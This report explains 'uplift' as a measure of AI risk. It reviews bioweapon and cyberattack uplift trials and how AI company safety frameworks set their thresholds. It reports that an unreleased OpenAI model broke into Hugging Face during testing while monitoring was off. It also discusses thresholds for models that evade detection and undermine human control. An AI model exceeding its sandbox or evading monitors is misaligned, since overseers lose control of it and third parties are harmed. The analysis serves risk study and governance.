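# Uplift as a measure of AI risk in cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous AI

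## What is uplift, and what does the idea take for granted?

In AI safety, uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever tools and help researchers assume the person would have anyway, usually an internet connection without AI. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) measure uplift to help decide which safeguards a new model needs. Researchers developed the measure mainly for biological weapons, where someone with a published recipe may still be unable to make a working weapon.

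Uplift differs from older safety tests because it compares AI help with a baseline. A chatbot that recites a microbiology textbook has produced alarming text, but people could already find that text in a library. When Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described its own trials of bioweapons planning, it argued that AI help should be judged against the easiest alternative, which for most people is the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of red teaming, the practice of trying to coax dangerous output from a model, in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Red teaming usually stops once the dangerous text appears, so it doesn't show whether a reader could have acted on the text or found it with a search engine.

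The word is also used more loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for such experiments, documents the differences. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, whether or not it is harmful. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) associates the word with bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. A headline about "uplift" may therefore refer to something harmless, such as a programmer finishing a job faster. The word also suggests a gain, although the measured effect can be zero or negative.

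### The formula

Take one person and one harmful task. Let p₁ be the probability that this person succeeds with the AI system, and p₀ the probability that the same person succeeds with baseline tools. Uplift is the difference:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

If a novice has a 2% chance of producing some toxin with a search engine and a 7% chance with an AI model, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

Nobody can cleanly measure how the same person performs a task both with and without AI, because the first attempt gives them experience that affects the second. A human uplift study avoids this problem by randomly splitting similar people into two groups, giving one group the AI system and comparing the groups' success rates. The result is an average, so it can hide a gifted or obsessive participant who succeeded only because of the AI, and that participant may be the one who most resembles a real attacker.

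Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio:

uplift ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

In the toxin example the ratio is 3.5. A ratio has no units, so researchers can compare results from quite different tasks. It isn't usable when the baseline is zero, because dividing by zero makes it infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the AI has made possible something the person could not do at all without it.

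When two models are measured against the same baseline, the difference and the ratio rank them in the same order, because both rise with p₁. The rankings can disagree when the baselines differ, as they do when researchers test models on different tasks or different people. Suppose one model raises novices' success from 1% to 5% at a hard task, and another raises it from 40% to 60% at an easier one. The first model looks more dangerous by ratio (5 against 1.5), but the second looks more dangerous by difference (20 percentage points against 4). If a thousand people attempted each task, the first model would add 40 successes and the second 200, so the difference is the better guide for counting extra harm. The ratio is more useful when the baseline is tiny, because a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds only about 0.01 percentage points but makes success a hundred times as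 likely.

Risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does, so neither number measures it alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Presumably much of that likelihood comes from accidents and from people who don't need AI.

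### Why the idea suited biology

Few people can culture cells or rebuild a virus, so p₀ is close to zero for nearly everybody and any rise matters. The materials are less of an obstacle. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas biological threats start from natural substances and common laboratory equipment. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers, and an AI tutor might supply it.

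The work also takes several steps, all of which must succeed. For three steps, the chance of overall success is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two. If each is 50%, the overall chance is 12.5%. An AI system that raises each to 60% raises the overall chance to 21.6%, so a gain of a fifth at each step produces a gain of nearly three quarters overall. But if the AI makes two steps certain and leaves the third at 1%, the attacker still fails 99 times in 100.

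Many biologists thought the hardest step would be the one that depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity group SecureBio, distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it is muscle memory, such as handling a pipette or keeping a dish sterile. Some is expert judgement that could in principle go into a manual but rarely does, and some belongs to a team rather than to any one member. They estimate that a beginner can learn the physical techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. They conclude that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience protects the public less than many people suppose. The estimates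 are based on the group's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not on an experiment.

Researchers studying biological risk could also assume an attacker who already wanted to cause mass harm and lacked only the means. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wrote this motive into their experiment in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They gave each participant a weapon, a target and a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a reason to attack. The participant then had to plan the remaining steps.

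### Two experiments, two answers

In most early studies, people wrote plans, which can look convincing without working. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead tested laboratory work, using ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done any. The task was to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. Three of the five participants with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Ten people are far too few to support a firm conclusion. During preparations for the study, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could take in video repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

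Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the larger test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Staff set goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to choose the reagents they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

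The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | What it involved | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | Measuring very small volumes accurately | 78% | 82% |
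| Cell culture (core) | Keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Assembling two loops of DNA without errors | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | Making a set quantity of the harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | Counting the RNA molecules in a sample | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core with the internet alone and four with AI, so measured uplift by the formula was −1.4 percentage points. The P value was 0.759: if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. The comparison between individual tasks also depends on the formula. Measured by difference, AI helped most with cell culture (about 14 points, against 6 for virus production), but measured by ratio, it helped more with virus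 production than with cell culture (about 1.5 against 1.25).

AI may still have helped in the laboratory. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also less able to detect an effect than planned. Its designers had expected core success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left roughly a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling in the odds of success. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but a moderate one remains possible.

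In the table, 6.6% of the internet group finished, although multiplying the group's three core rates together gives only about 1%. The steps were not independent, since people who managed one hard task were much more likely to manage another. A few able and persistent novices account for all the completions, which fits the worry about averages.

At about the same time, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a team from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested novices on biology that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they used eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, including multiple-choice questions on virology and coding tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) of novices with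 the internet alone, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe this as being 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy was about three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, and experts without AI scored 22.2%.

These results also call for some caution. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, switching between working with and without AI, and another 47 typically did one coding task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. Even with AI, the average novice got about five in six answers wrong. Still, the interval excludes 1 by a wide margin, and the AI group did better on seven of the eight sets.

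Both findings can hold because they concern different kinds of success. The studies used largely the same mid-2025 models, so a difference in AI ability does not explain the gap. Much of the gap arises because an AI can directly supply the answer to a question. On most of the question sets, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using AI. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%, so a novice who copied that model's answers would have beaten the assisted average. Participants in the laboratory, by contrast, had to carry out the advice by hand over several weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

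Wrong knowledge, as well as a lack of tacit skill, held back the laboratory participants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined their chat transcripts and notebooks. The cloning task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original records showed 56 people in the AI group requesting the correct pieces and only 12 finishing, which suggested that poor bench work was to blame. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and went on to use those. Only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, about double what the original records implied. A good part of the failure therefore came before the bench work, and the models had often given the bad advice. The paper adds that 2026 models no longer make several of these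 mistakes. The trial is best read as a measurement of one summer's models used by beginners, and a repeat could well find more uplift.

### Novices or experts?

Both experiments tested novices, but not everyone agrees that they are the right people to test. The main argument for testing them is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the means. A country of 200 million adults would then contain 200 such people, while a profession of 100,000 trained biologists would contain 0.1 on average. The extra attacks that AI causes in each group equal the number of would-be attackers times their uplift, so a small uplift for novices can cause more attacks than a large uplift for experts.

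That sum assumes that malice is equally common in both groups and that their attacks would be equally harmful. History gives some reason to doubt this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Experts can also ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. Safeguards introduced only after novices succeed in a trial may therefore come late.

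Direct evidence on experts is thin, partly because they are hard to study. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, explained for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established protocol. Two experts may also differ by twenty years of practice. An expert who already succeeds 60% of the time cannot gain more than 40 percentage points or a ratio of 1.67, so a ratio will nearly always make novices look like the greater concern. For experts, it may be more informative to measure time saved or harder tasks attempted.

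Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The most useful people to test may be those between novices and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, for the same reason that experts do. Gupta and colleagues recruited biology participants close to that level, requiring at least one relevant college course and excluding anyone who had finished a degree in the subject.

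### Five assumptions

Subtracting p₀ from p₁ is simple because the method assumes a human attacker, a fixed aim, a stable baseline, a shortage of skill that blocks the attack, and success that someone can observe. Biology meets these conditions reasonably well, though none perfectly.

The definition assumes a human attacker, since both probabilities are for a person. This assumption already fits the computer-based study poorly, because the AI often did better there without its user. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift experiment include a third group, the AI working alone, to show when the human is merely passing on its output. If the AI can do the whole task, how much it helps a person is no longer the main thing to know.

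Researchers hold motive constant by giving everyone in both groups a fixed aim, as the Amazon study did with its personas. The experiment therefore measures only how an AI system changes what people can do. It would miss cases where talking to the system changed what somebody wanted, or brought in people who would never have considered an attack.

A baseline is stable if p₀ changes slowly enough for subtracting it to be useful. The baseline also depends on what evaluators choose to compare the model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either the company's new model or Kimi K3, an existing AI model. This design measures marginal risk, the danger that one model adds when others are already available. Even if the trial found only a small difference, the new model could still help novices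 much more than a search engine would.

The idea of uplift also takes for granted that skill is scarce. Uplift matters if attackers are held back by the lack of something the AI can provide. If basic laboratory skill is as easy to acquire as Jia and colleagues believe, then other barriers matter more, such as the difficulty of getting materials or the fact that hardly anyone wants to try, and extra skill would change less than the trials imply. The Active Site trial could not test this because it supplied the equipment and materials.

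Success is easiest to observe in the laboratory studies, where a machine counted living cells and sequencing showed whether the DNA was right. Planning studies have to rely on judgement. In the Amazon study, experts estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each written plan was to lead to mass casualties, and no one can check those estimates. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that uplift is poorly defined until researchers specify who the attacker is, what that person wants and what resources they have. If a lone attacker wants to cause a public disturbance, finishing the protocol at all might count as success. If the attacker wants to poison particular people, and so needs a certain quantity of purified toxin, researchers would measure how much of a harmless stand-in compound the participant produced.

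## How did uplift spread from biology to other AI risks?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. In them, they specify the attackers and harms that concern them. Each framework also sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company calls for stronger protections. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

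All three companies worried about more than biology from the start. The habit of comparing people who have AI with people without it spread from biology to the other risks, and the word "uplift" spread later. Google DeepMind added the word to its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research in February 2025, then removed it from the AI research thresholds seven months later.

### The first frameworks

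According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Autonomous replication means an AI system copies itself, obtains resources and keeps running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. This threshold did not measure uplift, because a system that copies itself could be dangerous with nobody using it.

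OpenAI (2023) went into more detail in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to keep developing it only if it rated high or below. It described the levels as speculative.

For weapons, OpenAI effectively measured uplift, though not under that name, by comparing the model with what people already had. It rated a model low if the model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known weapon. It rated a model high if the model let someone with an introductory university course in the subject make a weapon, or let an expert develop a new one.

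OpenAI's cyber risk levels started with helping human attackers and moved up to automating attacks. A model rated medium if it made attackers much faster at key tasks, and OpenAI suggested a doubling of speed as the test. Researchers could check that by timing hackers with and without the model. That test didn't apply to the high and critical levels, where the model found software flaws and built attacks on them without human intervention.

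For persuasion, OpenAI compared the model's output with human writing and conversation. The scale ran from a low-quality article, through a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, to content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human work, and that a model could make it nearly free. The autonomy levels had no human comparison group either. A model was rated medium if it could obtain resources, such as by renting a cloud computer or completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. It was rated critical if it could survive and replicate "in the wild", copy itself out of the company's systems, or do AI research entirely on its own.

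Google DeepMind (2024) separated help for humans from automation more clearly. One cyber threshold, "enablement", covered a model that lets an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical infrastructure. Another, "autonomy", covered a model that fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind noted that people with limited expertise can already attack such organisations. Automation would therefore matter because it would make attacks cheaper and more numerous, even if it gave attackers no new skill.

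The companies also borrowed from one another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind. Footnotes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credit Anthropic for the idea of paired reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta for help with the criteria for choosing risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) cites guidance from the British government alongside the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks. Similar thresholds at two companies are therefore only weak evidence that either chose well.

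### Google's changing vocabulary

Google's wording is the easiest to follow because each threshold has a name. Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025. Google issued version 3.0 that September and version 3.1 (Google, 2026) in April 2026.

| Risk | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
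|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Amateur enablement; expert enablement (biology only) | Uplift (all CBRN weapons) | Uplift | Uplift, with a lower "tracked" level added |
| Cyberattacks | Enablement; autonomy | Uplift; autonomy | Uplift | Uplift |
| AI research | Levels 1 and 2 | Uplift; autonomy | Acceleration; automation | Acceleration; automation |
| Manipulation | None | None | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) |
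| AI escaping human control | Autonomy | Instrumental reasoning | Instrumental reasoning (illustrative) | Stealth and situational awareness |

The categories of attacker changed along with the names. Version 1.0 described the people using the model for biology as amateurs or as experts with at least a doctorate. Google DeepMind replaced both in version 2.0 with a "low-resourced actor", and Google widened this in version 3.0 to actors with low to medium resources. The framework now classifies attackers by their resources rather than their training. This avoids the argument over whether to test novices or experts, but it leaves evaluators to decide how much biology a low-resourced attacker knows.

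The gain that counts as uplift changed too. In version 1.0, an amateur had to become more able to cause severe harm "compared to other means". In version 2.0, the cyber uplift threshold required a fall in the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Since version 3.0, the weapons and cyber thresholds have both required additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines three quantities:

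expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a criminal group can attack 50 companies a year and succeeds 10% of the time, so it breaks into five. An AI system then lets it attack 500 a year with the same success rate, and it breaks into 50. Uplift per attempt, p₁ − p₀, is zero, yet there are ten times as many victims. Under Google's current wording, that increase can count as uplift, but no trial can measure expected harm directly. An experiment can estimate the chance of success and perhaps the time saved, but someone still has to guess how many people will attack and how much damage they will do.

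Version 3.0 also dropped the cyber autonomy threshold, and Google gave no reason in the text. Automated attacks can still count toward the remaining cyber threshold, but only if they amount to uplift "with high impact cyber attacks". A model that automated thousands of small break-ins would probably have reached the old threshold, but whether it would reach the remaining one depends on whether Google adds the small harms together.

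The word "uplift" had been stretched furthest in AI research. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used it for a model that substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. There is no attacker in this case, and the model speeds up a whole field. "Acceleration" describes this more accurately, and "automation" now covers a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

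The original autonomy threshold concerned a model that rents hardware and runs more copies of itself. Google DeepMind classed this as a misuse risk, which assumes a human wrongdoer. Version 2.0 replaced it with thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", at which a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might deliberately undermine human control. Version 3.1 reduced these to a single stealth threshold. Google had described the earlier levels as illustrative, but a model that reaches the new one must undergo periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside the company.

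### Anthropic and OpenAI take other routes

In October 2024, Anthropic decided that autonomous replication at the level it had first set did not justify stronger safeguards. Reaching that level would no longer trigger them automatically, only more testing and faster preparation. The same update added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic began using the word "uplift" in its description of a weapons threshold, which covered models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current thresholds don't use the word.

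The current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, revised in May 2026, applies when a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This still involves a comparison with a world without the model, but the comparison is about whom the team must hire. An experiment that gives novices a chatbot would therefore reveal little about whether a model meets the threshold.

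Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks or persuasion in this policy. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers narrower legal definitions in separate documents. The lack of a threshold therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has no rules on hacking. The version in force took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on a page updated on 2 December.

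OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. This also removed the test of whether attackers worked twice as fast, which had been the only cyber threshold that a study of human hackers could check directly. OpenAI dropped persuasion too, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and split autonomy into several parts. AI self-improvement kept formal thresholds, while autonomous replication became a subject for further research.

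The same revision specified the baseline for biology. A model reaches the High threshold if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The cyber thresholds specify neither a user nor a year, but the comparison that began in biology became a condition for every risk OpenAI tracks, including cyber. One of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a risk, "net new", requires that people could not already cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

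OpenAI also made its top cyber risk level, "critical", easier to reach. In 2023, a model reached that level only if it could produce working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new attack strategies by itself. Under the 2025 version, the attacks on unknown flaws only have to work against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a model can still reach the level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies by itself.

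### What the laws added

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework exists mainly for legal reasons. OpenAI uses it as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as its public summary under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's governance framework and its Preparedness Framework define serious harm very differently. In the governance framework, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in EU law. Its definition includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.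 An attack that killed 100 people would therefore meet only the governance framework's threshold for deaths.

Material contribution is also a different test from uplift. If an attacker uses an AI model for a step he could have completed with a search engine, the model has contributed to the attack, but its uplift may be close to zero. OpenAI uses both ideas, defining harm in terms of contribution and some of its risk tiers in terms of uplift.

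The legal categories brought back subjects that OpenAI had set aside. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework had called persuasion and dropped, and gives loss of control its own set of tiers. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes conduct by an AI system that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Because this definition concerns what the AI itself does, it doesn't require that any human has become more capable.

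European rules may have influenced Google as well. Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and that version also used the EU's phrase "systemic risk" in its section on updates. Google did not say the law was the reason.

### The thresholds now

In the table, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, and its numbered tiers come from the governance framework. OpenAI also has a Tier 1 for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which covers weaker abilities such as giving experts minor uplift with weapons.

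| Risk | Company and threshold | Human user | Baseline | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Significant help in obtaining and using a weapon that could be catastrophic |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | A well-funded team | Needing a rare specialist, for example with only the best AI of 2023 | The team can design and deploy the weapon without that specialist |
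| CBRN weapons | Google, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| CBRN weapons | Google, tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | A material risk of significant but not severe harm |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 | Novices can create a known threat |
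| Novel or automated biological weapons | OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody | Not stated | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can run production alone |
| Cyberattacks | Google, uplift level 1 | Not specified | No generative AI | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | Small organisations (Tier 2 only) | Existing bottlenecks, with no date | Attacks can grow in scale, for example because the model automates them |
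| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | Nobody, or someone who sets a broad goal | Not stated | The model alone can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and execute new kinds of attack |
| Manipulation | Google, level 1 (exploratory) | Not specified | No generative AI | Systematic, substantial changes in belief and behaviour that lead to extra severe harm |
| Manipulation | OpenAI | No tiers yet | No tiers yet | No tiers yet |
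| AI research | Anthropic | None required | Its own research staff, or progress without much help from AI | Full replacement of those staff at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress due to automation |
| AI research | Google, acceleration level 1 | Not specified | Historical rates of progress | Substantially faster AI progress |
| AI research | Google, automation level 1 | None | The cost of a human team | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI capabilities |
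| AI research | OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Help equal to a strong mid-career engineer for each of them |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | None | The pace of progress in 2024 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time |
| Loss of control | Anthropic | None | None | A heavily relied-on AI could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
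| Loss of control | Google, stealth tracked level | None | None | Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |
| Loss of control | OpenAI, Tier 2 | None | An expert human, as a yardstick | The model matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection |
| Loss of control | OpenAI, Tier 3 | None | The best human experts, as a yardstick | The model surpasses them, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

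The weapons thresholds come closest to the formula for uplift. Most specify a kind of person and something that person could not do before. But Anthropic's threshold for known weapons only implies a baseline, through the word "help", and OpenAI's most serious biological threshold includes a case in which no human is involved.

OpenAI's cyber tiers combine uplift to attackers with the automation of attacks, which Google DeepMind once treated separately. Tier 2 describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which a model can provide by automating entire attacks. Evaluators could therefore decide that a model has reached the tier by testing the model alone. This may be sensible, since a small gang does gain capability from an automated attacker. But it means that "uplift" in a cyber assessment need not refer to a comparison between groups of people.

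OpenAI and Google, the two companies that address manipulation, both describe their work on it as exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. Google takes the baseline and measure of harm for its manipulation threshold from its weapons threshold, but does not specify who does the manipulating.

The loss-of-control thresholds don't use uplift. OpenAI mentions human experts as a comparison for the model's own abilities, not as users who become more capable with its help. Anthropic's threshold also depends on how the system is used, since it requires that people rely heavily on the AI and give it access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be below the threshold in one company and above it in another.

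None of the weapons thresholds sets a number for uplift, either as a difference or as a ratio. OpenAI calls its decisions a "holistic judgment", and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. A trial result alone therefore can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and much depends on how a company handles unclear evidence. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. By that standard, the Active Site laboratory trial would not have cleared the models it tested, because it could not exclude a moderate effect.

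### OpenAI's rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would replace the Preparedness Framework. The company said the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

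OpenAI had partly anticipated such a break-in in its existing framework. It warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring meant to contain it. But long-range autonomy was only a research category, with no threshold of its own. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring had not been running because the company underestimated what the model could do.

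OpenAI then required monitoring for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required. Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards.

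The old thresholds stayed in use during the rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at this level until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards. In the same announcement, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

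On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline of its safety practices. It covers containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

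## Does AI help less skilled people carry out cyberattacks?

Trials of the chatbots available in 2024 and 2025 found some signs that AI helped less skilled people with hacking exercises, but only weak evidence that it helped them complete a whole attack. A trial published in November 2026 found a much larger effect. Its participants directed an AI agent, which can operate a computer and carry out many steps by itself, instead of asking a chatbot for advice.

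AI companies pay particular attention to less skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reviewed its members' cyber thresholds and found that these thresholds rarely cover highly skilled, well-funded groups that use AI. The Forum acknowledges that such groups may be able to do the most harm.

### How a hacking trial works

In hacking trials, researchers split volunteers into groups at random, as in the biology trials, but often sort them by skill first. Everyone attacks practice computers built with deliberate weaknesses, usually in an exercise called "capture the flag". Each computer holds a hidden piece of text, the flag, and participants prove they have broken in by submitting it.

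A real break-in takes several steps, so researchers often build the exercise as an attack chain, which runs from first contact with the target to the final harm. They count how many steps each person completes, so they can distinguish someone who fails at the start from someone who fails just before the end.

Hacking is in some ways easier to test than biology. Recovering a flag, a secret string hidden in the target system, leaves little doubt that an attempt succeeded. A practice computer can run the same software as a real one, and an attempt takes hours instead of weeks.

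Real hackers can also retry with little effort, which makes a small uplift harder to dismiss. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into any one company and tries 50 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. If AI raises the chance per company to 5%, the overall chance is about 92%. An uplift of 3 percentage points per attempt therefore becomes about 29 points over the campaign. A trial with a few dozen people in each group would almost certainly miss the 3-point uplift.

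### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people, some novices and some more technical, and gave half of them access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial used three attack chains, one on network operations, one on exploiting operating systems, and one on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

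Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) explain in RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity.

Most uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help less skilled people more, but they describe the evidence as limited.

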